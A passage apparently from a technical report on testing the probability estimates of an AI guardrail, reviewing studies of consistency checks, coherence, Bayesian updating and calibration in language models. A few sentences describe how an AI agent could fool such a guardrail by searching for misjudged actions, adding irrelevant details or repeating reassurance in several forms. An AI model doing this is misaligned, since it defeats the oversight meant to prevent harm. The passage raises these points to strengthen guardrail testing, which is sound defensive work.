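Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such checks to find errors in systems that outperform the people evaluating them. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not affect the game, so the rating should not change. They tested 200,000 such positions, and the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

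Even a superhuman program was therefore badly wrong about a few individual positions. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Looking for bad positions with a genetic algorithm turned up to nine times as many large failures as drawing positions at random. A random sample of questions may similarly understate how often a guardrail would fail against an AI agent that searched for actions the guardrail misjudges.

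In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records, and then decided again based on altered versions of those records. In 78 cases it denied bail on the original record but approved it on a version that was clearly worse, for example one with an additional crime.

Fluri and colleagues assembled 380 forecasting questions whose answers were not yet known, most of them from the Autocast dataset. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, but GPT-3.5-turbo's sums were off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs, and GPT-4's in 10.9%. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The two products differed by more than 0.04 in 68.6% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 58.8% for GPT-4. In a separate test with paraphrased questions, random variation between runs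 explained less than a fifth of the large violations.

Fluri and colleagues then instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. Its large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. The increases could be due to chance, since there were only 104 sets of paraphrases and 51 sets of Bayes' rule questions, but there was no sign that making GPT-4 more consistent on negation had made it more consistent on the other tests. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a model that passes simple checks may still have errors that the checks do not find.

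### A pull towards 50%

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the errors. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). The models deviated from zero in the same way as people had in earlier psychology experiments that used the same sums. Sums with as many positive terms as negative ones averaged near zero, while sums with more positive terms came out too high.

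A constant pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a judge draws N imaginary samples of an event and combines them with a prior centred on 0.5. If θ is the judge's underlying probability and β the strength of that prior, the average stated probability is

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, a judge whose underlying probability is θ states 0.8θ + 0.1, so 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.01 becomes 0.108. The sum above has an extra positive term, so 0.1 is left over. The larger models deviated less, and their answers varied less when the same question was repeated, as would happen if they drew more samples. However, the data could not distinguish this explanation from one in which noise corrupts the samples.

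A negation check cannot detect this distortion, because the judge gives 0.8θ + 0.1 to the event and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 to its absence, and these always add up to one. The tester's choice of rules therefore determines which faults a test can reveal. For a guardrail with a threshold below 0.5, the pull towards 0.5 at least errs towards blocking, because it raises every probability under 0.5 and never takes a higher one below 0.5.

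### Ten checks and their relation to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues automated the method and applied it to ten rules. They started from two sets of yes-or-no questions with known answers: 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that language models had generated from news articles. All the events took place after the tested models' training data ended.

GPT-4o then used these base questions to write groups of logically related questions. From a question about A it wrote one about "not A", and from questions about A and B it wrote others about "A and B" and "A or B". Random combinations tend to be absurd, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a language model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and the authors kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected groups whose questions did not have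 the intended logical relation. If a question and its supposed negation left some outcomes uncovered, for instance because their deadlines differed, a perfectly coherent forecaster would fail the check.

The forecasters were eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most answered 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each check, but cost limited o1-preview to 50 per check. The table gives each rule and the share of groups from the forecasting sites on which o1-mini reached the failure threshold of V = 0.01. In the rules, F is the forecaster's stated probability. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between the average violation V and the Brier score. Since lower is better for both, a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters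 were more accurate.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(B) if B restates A | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(A and B) is at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
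| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) and at most 1 | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
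| All checks | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the alternative measure based on simulated noise, the correlations for all checks together were 0.85 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.66 on news questions. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in Brier scores, while a correlation of 0.85 accounts for about 72%, so the strength of the relationship depends a lot on the questions and the measure. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on negation were if anything slightly less accurate.

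A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question would pass seven of the ten checks, failing only But, Cond and CondCond. For example, Cond would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. Cond and CondCond also have the highest correlations on both sets of questions. This may be because they penalise a forecaster for moving its answers towards 0.5, which also makes it inaccurate, whereas Negation and AndOr do not. The But check tests the same identity that revealed the pull towards 0.5 in Zhu and Griffiths' experiment.

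Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, because very weak models would have inflated the correlation. They also found that error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for news, lower than for the consistency checks. Consistency therefore seems to help predict accuracy beyond what general ability predicts, though a handful of related models is weak evidence for this. When they used arbitrage to make a forecaster's answers more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

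One advantage of consistency checks is that testers can run them before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028, for which testers can already measure consistency but not accuracy.

### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar chose events simple enough for a complete check of coherence, which testing ten separate rules does not provide. They drew 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date between August and December 2025. For each, a model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of one, without the company's name. It then gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a particular range. The four basic ranges were below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The questions covered every event that can be built from these ranges except the impossible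 and the certain ones, 14 in all.

Every question went to a fresh session with the same instruction to act as a forecaster. Andrews argues for holding the role fixed because a model's answers in one role may not need to be consistent with its answers in another.

Of the 365,100 answers collected, 345,500 came from one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers chose it for detailed study partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six, far more than rounding could explain.

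Across 15 models, the average profit varied by a factor of nearly 100, with Mistral Small 3.2 the highest at 0.199. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest profit, even though it dates from August 2025 and the test included much newer and generally stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Coherence on this task therefore didn't follow general ability very closely.

Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, unsurprisingly, since nobody can predict daily returns well. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster using that distribution's probabilities for the four ranges would score about 0.205 on average. The rankings by coherence and accuracy still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in profit by more than sampling error could explain, but only 32 did in Brier score.

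Questions that linked several events produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks together and added 16 events that combined their ranges, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Adding events can raise the profit but not lower it, so part of such an increase could come from the larger set. They therefore also compared linked and unlinked sets of eight events each. In the linked sets, the combined events added up to one of the single-stock events, while in the unlinked sets they were spread out to avoid this. Profits were higher in the linked sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 in the equivalent test with two days. Real questions about harm usually involve many linked events, so testing isolated events probably makes a model look more coherent than it is.

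Small changes to the prompt also mattered, even with the events held fixed:

- **Irrelevant notes.** The authors added one of seven remarks from the person requesting the forecast. Most of them raised the profit, including remarks about having had coffee and about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from optimism about the stock and from a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the profit tenfold.
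- **Useful information.** Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit. Instructing the model to count them itself, and then apply its judgment, raised it considerably. Naming the company raised it a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.
- **Asking about several events at once.** Putting an event and its complement in the same question reduced the profit. Putting all 14 events in one question reduced it almost to the level of rounding error.
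- **Averaging.** Averaging five answers to the same question helped only slightly, because 95% of answers were identical in all five runs.

A tenfold increase from 0.002 gives only about 0.02, so these errors are not huge in absolute terms. But a guardrail receives its description of an action from another AI system, and that system could include many irrelevant details. A coherence score from clean prompts would not show how the Predictor responds to such descriptions.

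The experiments also included questions about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the basic figure.

### From coherence to accuracy

The correlations between coherence and accuracy in these experiments arise partly because random noise in an answer makes it both less accurate and less likely to fit the other answers. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, point out that measuring both properties on the same judgments can therefore create a spurious correlation. Andrews and Sarkar measured both on the same 14 forecasts, and Paleka and colleagues used overlapping questions.

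One can put a lower limit on this effect for Mistral Small 3.2. Its average profit means that, on average, at least one answer per stock-day was about 0.2 from the nearest coherent set. Replacing its answers with that set would reduce its Brier penalty by at least 0.2² = 0.04 in total over the 14 events, or about 0.003 per event, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models. The training data of several models also extended past the test dates, and a model that had memorised the outcomes would score perfectly on both coherence and accuracy.

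Zhu and colleagues avoided the arithmetic problem in a study of people by comparing each person's coherence on one set of questions only with their accuracy on another. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 three-card deals would contain one suit, two suits or three, along with other sets of alternatives, and answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn. Incoherence was the difference between 1,000 and the sum of the estimates for a complete set of alternatives. Of the 30 correlations between coherence and accuracy in each group, 25 were significantly positive for the 45 poker novices, 16 for the 37 amateurs and 27 for the 186 experts, and none were significantly negative. So coherence and accuracy do seem to be linked in people, at least when both tests involve similar problems.

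More coherent people also tend to make more accurate real forecasts. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire on how well people apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, it predicted accuracy better than any other individual or demographic measure they collected. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) adjusts each person's answers towards coherence, then gives more coherent people more weight in the average. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

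A common formula weights each person's answers by e^(−βι), where ι is the distance from those answers to the nearest coherent set and β controls how strongly the formula favours coherence. If two people have distances of 0.1 and 0.3 and β is 10, the more coherent one gets 88% of the weight. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed six experiments and found that such weighting generally improved accuracy but sometimes reduced it, especially when it favoured the most coherent people very strongly.

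They suggest two reasons why coherence can indicate accuracy. In some tasks, the correct answer comes from applying the rules of probability to given information, so following the rules produces accurate answers. In others, such as general knowledge questions, coherence is only a sign that someone knows the subject, and it is a less useful sign when the way the questions are asked makes coherence trivial to achieve. Collins and colleagues also found that coherence on one task was of limited use in predicting accuracy on another.

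When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one question, the model saw the related questions together and could make its numbers add up without knowing anything more about the stock. A tester who wants to use coherence as evidence of accuracy should probably ask each question in a separate session.

A comparison between models also can't establish whether a particular answer deserves trust, which a guardrail has to determine. Potash's comparison of two routes to the same answer is more relevant, because it works question by question. Within each of the seven models, the rank correlation between the gap separating the routes and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the routes differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the error was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where they differed by less than 0.1. Part of this is again arithmetic, because two answers that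 are far apart cannot both be close to the truth, and that limits what one can conclude from the correlation.

The same experiment shows that the easy checks now catch few errors on problems where the prompt contains all the evidence. For every model, the probabilities of the possible hidden facts typically added up to within 0.02 of one. Most failures appeared only when a model had to infer a hidden fact and reason through it. The two exceptions were both on questions about interventions. In one, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.67 for the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if a laboratory imposed slow charging. This was the rate among batteries that had actually been charged slowly, many of which came from a better production line. The model's own answers to the component questions implied the correct figure of 0.61. Catching this kind of error is useful because a guardrail also has to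 predict what will happen if someone takes an action.

More reasoning did not remove the incoherence. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. This comparison mixes different developers and settings, but when Potash reworded the same question for the same model, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers either. Since more search did reduce Leela's incoherence, these results suggest that extra computing at run time helps only if the system uses it in the right way.

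Averaging over several wordings helps some models more than others. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, 0.26 in log-odds. Averaging would remove much of GLM's mismatch, because its sign mostly changed with the wording, but would leave the part of Gemini's that persisted across wordings.

### Making the answers consistent

If incoherence causes most of a forecaster's error, removing it should make the forecasts much better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of removing it from the forecasts of a version of GPT-5.1 that searches the news before answering. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and generated related questions for each: its negation, a full set of alternatives, and a chain of broader and narrower events. The average squared mismatch between the probabilities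 of an event and its negation was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 0.22. This is much worse than in Potash's experiment, probably in part because the system searched for evidence separately for each question.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that alternatives add up to one |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |
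| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile answers and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

One method of making the forecasts perfectly consistent on the tested rules improved them slightly, and another made them worse. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than twice as much as adjusting the forecasts to a consistent set, even though it left more than half of the violations in place. The best results came from a model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions. Without the reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as from the purely mathematical correction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the evidence and arguments in the reasoning, and comparing related questions is a way to combine them.

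A mismatch also doesn't show which answer to correct. On the questions where the two routes differed most, the route through the hidden fact was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found a larger difference between Jev and Laya, two systems that sort text into categories and report probabilities. Each system chose among 150 kinds of customer request, either directly or by first assigning probabilities to ten broad domains and then to the requests within each. Starting with the domains lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3 points. The Scientist AI's design uses the Explainer partly to make answers more coherent, but these results give no general reason to expect that adding intermediate steps will also make answers more accurate. Developers would have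 to test this on their own Predictor, using questions with known answers.

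## Tests of how beliefs change with evidence

A predictor can give coherent answers at every moment and still respond badly to new information. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.1 that a clean-up script points at the live database and 0.9 that it doesn't. After reading a log file, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to one, so they pass a negation check. But if the Predictor would have moved to 0.6 whatever the log file contained, it should have given 0.6 before reading it. Asking for "the probability of A given B" comes closer to testing how the Predictor responds to evidence, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from its answer once B is in its context.

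### The martingale property

Let p₀ be the present probability of a statement A, and let p₁ be its probability after some evidence arrives. The evidence can take several values e, and a Bayesian who sees e moves to P(A given e). By the law of total probability,

p₀ = Σ_e P(e) × P(A given e) = E[p₁].

The present probability is therefore the average of the possible future ones, each weighted by how likely it is. The same argument applies at every later step, so the sequence of probabilities is what mathematicians call a martingale. A Bayesian's probability may change a lot, but nobody can predict from its present value whether it will go up or down.

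In the earlier example, the live server's name appeared in the log file for 36 of 100 scripts, which raised the probability that each of those scripts pointed at the live database from 0.1 to 0.25. Only one of the other 64 scripts pointed at the live database, so the probability for each of them fell to 1/64, or about 0.016. The weighted average is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 1/64 = 0.1, the same as the probability before anyone read the log.

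The result of a test depends on where the weights come from. If the tester uses the predictor's own probabilities for the evidence, the equation is another coherence rule. If the tester averages over the evidence that actually occurs, a perfect Bayesian can fail because its prior is wrong. For example, the earlier forecaster that started at 0.001 for these scripts would rise, on average, to about 0.0012 after one log file and keep rising with more evidence. The tester can also cause a failure by selecting the evidence. If the Predictor sees only logs that mention the live server, it will move from 0.1 to 0.25 every time, even if its answers are flawless.

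### Belief movement

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test that needs only a record of changing probabilities. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof starts from an identity for a single step:

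(p_{t+1} − p_t)² − [p_t(1 − p_t) − p_{t+1}(1 − p_{t+1})] = (2p_t − 1)(p_t − p_{t+1}).

The first factor on the right is already known at time t, and the second has an average of zero because of the martingale property. So movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average at each step, and therefore over any number of steps.

Suppose the Predictor's probability that a script will lose customer records goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 as engineers learn more, then to 1 when the records are lost. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.01, for a total movement of 0.51. Uncertainty fell from 0.25 to zero, so the Predictor moved about twice as much as a Bayesian would on average.

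This one stream proves nothing, because a Bayesian's movement also varies by luck. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. If the first toss is heads, her probability goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, her probability drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. The average of the two is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty. They also prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A movement of 0.51 is well below both. Low movement in a single stream is never suspicious, since a Bayesian's probability that something won't happen may rise from 0.5 to 1 in tiny steps as time passes without it.

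Over many streams of probability estimates, chance differences between the movement in beliefs and the fall in uncertainty average out, so an ordinary significance test can check whether the mean difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using this test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. They applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

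The test detects forgetting much more easily than entrenchment. The right-hand side of the identity is positive on average when probabilities tend to fall back towards 0.5, as they do if a forecaster forgets old evidence. In simulations with 20 signals, shrinking the log-odds of the previous belief by 25% at every update produced 2.44 times the justified movement. Exaggerating those log-odds by 25%, a form of confirmation bias that entrenches earlier beliefs, produced 0.90 times the justified movement.

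Random error in the answers also looks like excess movement, and the Predictor's answers may contain such error from sampling. If the errors are independent with variance σ², each step adds 2σ² on average. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would add 0.1 over 20 steps, enough to raise the ratio from 1 to about 1.4 for a stream that starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty. A tester would need to repeat each question to estimate the noise and subtract its effect.

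A predictor that never updates passes this test, since its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero. Adding the true outcome to the end of each stream does not always expose such a predictor. If it is stuck at 0.5, both quantities become 0.25, so it still passes. The earlier predictor that returned 0.1 for all 1,000 actions, of which 100 were harmful, also passes, because both quantities average 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a signal has the same beliefs as a Bayesian who never received it. They consider it reasonable in some settings for the test to allow this, but a guardrail that ignores a crucial log file is dangerous. A tester therefore also has to check that the Predictor responds to evidence that should change its answer.

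### Predictions without new evidence

A model that makes up its own data learns nothing about the world from it, so on average its predictions should stay the same. This is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used it to test in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn from examples in a prompt without retraining. They gave models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and had the models generate further flips. If the property holds, the hundredth generated flip should have the same probability of heads as the first, averaged over many runs.

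When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. With 100 flips, deviations were more common. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diseases in words. These models are old, but long sequences are a general problem, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong somewhere in 100 steps. The Scientist AI's Explainer also adds statements that nobody has observed, so developers should test whether its answers drift as it adds more of them.

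The same logic applies to computing time. A predictor can answer at once, or after more reasoning or sampling. If its slow answers average 0.16 on all the questions where its quick answer is 0.1, and the slow answers are better, it could have improved those quick answers by adding 0.06. A quick answer makes good use of the available computation only if nobody can predict whether more computation will raise or lower it.

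More computation does not change P_n, so if a quick and a slow answer to the same question differ, at least one of them is off from P_n by at least half the difference. In the earlier example, the one-step estimate for the clean-up script was 0.1 and the estimate through intermediate statements was 0.23, so at least one of them is off by at least 0.065. Half the difference is a lower limit on the approximation gap, like the arbitrage profit, but for a single question.

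The absence of drift puts no upper limit on the error in the quick answers. Suppose the quick answers come from the earlier predictor that returned 0.1 for all 1,000 actions, and the slow answers match P_n, at 0.5 for 200 actions and 0 for the rest. Every quick answer is wrong, but there is no drift because the slow answers also average 0.1. A tester should therefore record how far individual answers move, as well as whether they drift on average. Even then, the quick and slow answers may share an error that the extra computation would not reveal.

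Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. They told Llama 3.1 8B to give its answers in one list, so that each answer could depend on the earlier ones, and read the probability of every option directly from the model. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret the stable probabilities as a coherent belief that the model's first answers don't reflect.

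Their accuracy figures make that interpretation doubtful for the basic version of the method. On the commonsense benchmark, answers from the long lists were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered the question directly. When they started each list with five of the model's direct answers, drift fell and accuracy returned to 78%. At least some of the drift therefore probably came from the unusual instruction to write a list, rather than from extra computation improving a hasty answer. Fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones greatly reduced the drift, but calibration did not always improve as drift fell. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibrated answers.

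Written reasoning is a more natural way to spend computing time. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether it pulls models towards their first opinion. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, about contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and about whether a conference had accepted a paper. Another language model read the reasoning and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly each step supported the claim. He and colleagues then fitted

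change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

For a Bayesian, M is zero. A positive M means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, a pattern called entrenchment. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.037, a belief of 0.9 moves up by about 0.03 per step relative to a belief of 0.1, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. Across all setups, M averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it.

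In forecasting, setups with M further from zero also had worse Brier scores, which suggests that M detects something harmful. He et al. did not find this link for paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is itself a noisy judgment. M stays at zero if every belief rises by the same amount, because the constant in the fit absorbs the drift. If models hedge at the start and write more firmly at the end, the belief scores will become more extreme even if the models' probabilities haven't changed. A positive M also doesn't show which answer is at fault, because first answers that are too close to 0.5 would produce it just as well as final answers that are too extreme.

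### Updating on real evidence

When models receive real data, they may have the opposite problem. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best candidate among many possible proteins, molecules or reactions. They chose a batch of experiments, saw the results and chose again. A language model read their reasoning and estimated how probable they thought it was that each ingredient was part of the best candidate.

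Akke and colleagues applied both He and colleagues' fit and the movement test, correcting each for noise. The fit needs correcting because a belief measured too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, which pushes M below zero even for a Bayesian. This bias would have hidden entrenchment in the earlier study rather than created it. After the corrections, M was still negative and movement was still too high for every model, with or without the chemical names in the prompt. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. A poor prior could explain part of that first jump, but the excess movement continued at every step, so overreaction to the data seems the more likely main cause.

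These tests detect a bias but do not measure how much evidence a belief is worth to a model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured that with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no preference among possible coins and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The estimated probability of heads is 0.5 after either 1 head in 2 tosses or 32 heads in 64, but new tosses should move the estimate much further in the first case. Li and colleagues gave models either a full record of 64 tosses or a one-line count of heads and tails, then added 16 new tosses. They compared how much the old and new evidence influenced the models' estimates to calculate how many tosses the old evidence counted as. For a Bayesian, it counts as 64 in either format.

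Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave the record of 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to the correct 64 than the smallest. For example, suppose half of the first 64 tosses are heads, followed by 12 heads in the next 16. After the first 64 tosses, a Bayesian, a model that treats the summary as 9 tosses and a model that treats it as 151 would all estimate 0.5. After the next 16, the Bayesian would estimate 0.55, the first model 0.65 and the second 0.52.

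Small differences in presentation had large effects. When Li and colleagues continued the old record on the same line instead of starting a new one, some models almost ignored the same 16 tosses. Qwen3.5-397B gave the summary as much weight as 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, but as much as 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. Two testers using different formats could therefore report overreaction and underreaction in the same model, and neither result would describe the model in general. In a guardrail, this sensitivity to format is a fault as well as a testing problem, just like sensitivity to irrelevant details.

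Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, they treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 in both formats. If they miscounted, they used the wrong total. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both formats a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Extra computation helps here because the task has a short correct procedure, which most questions about harm lack.

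*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information, the beliefs decoded from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activations changed by about the right amount at first, but by too little in later rounds. In early rounds, these internal updates were also closer to Bayes' rule than the updates the models stated, so a model can fail a test of its stated answers because of how it expresses a belief.

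Training can improve how models update their beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, compared versions of Gemma 2 9B on a task with five rounds. In each round, the model recommended one of three flights to a user and learned from the user's choice. The version trained to copy an exact Bayesian program agreed with that program's recommendation 84% of the time. The version trained on the user's actual choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model did little better than chance. In principle, enough training on actual choices should also lead to nearly Bayesian recommendations, so this shortfall is probably an example of the approximation gap. Agreement on the best flight is a fairly easy standard, because a model can choose the right flight with the wrong probabilities.

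Another option is to let ordinary code apply Bayes' rule and use the language model only to judge how strongly each piece of evidence favours the claim. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tries this and notes that it counts evidence twice when the pieces depend on each other. In the clean-up example, a log that doesn't mention the live server lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.016. If the system then reads a copy of that log and treats it as independent evidence, the probability falls to 0.002. An AI agent could exploit this by supplying the same reassurance in several forms. To reduce the double counting, the paper's system shows the model a summary of the earlier evidence with each new piece. Removing the summary worsened the Brier score by 0.0057, but the 95% interval (−0.0122 to 0.0290) includes zero, so it is unclear whether the summary helps.

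## Measuring calibration against outcomes

Comparing a predictor's estimates with what happened can expose errors caused by a wrong prior, even if the predictor follows Bayes' rule at every step. But the usual measure of calibration can be zero when the error is large, and most tests have too few outcomes to check small probabilities.

### Calibration and sharpness

Let f(x) be the probability that a predictor returns for a query x, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, define a predictor as calibrated if, for every value v that it returns,

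E[y | f(x) = v] = v.

Write r for the left-hand side, the real frequency of the event among queries that received the same answer. The expected Brier score then splits into two parts:

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)].

The first part is the squared calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated predictor. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) calls the second part a sharpness term. It is low when the predictor separates events that happen from events that don't, and high when it gives both the same probability. The table applies this decomposition to the earlier 1,000 actions, of which 200 had a harm probability of 0.5 and the rest were harmless.

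| Predictor | Calibration part | Sharpness part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_n (0.5 or 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 for every action | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 for every action | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

The last predictor understates the overall risk by a factor of ten, yet this adds only 0.0081 to its score. Brier scores generally give little weight to rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in which half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. The first forecaster would probably still be the better choice for a guardrail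 against rare disasters.

Calibration alone can also rank a less informed forecaster higher. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because 20% of the favourites win and none of the others do. The second forecast is still more useful, and its Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

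### Expected calibration error and its faults

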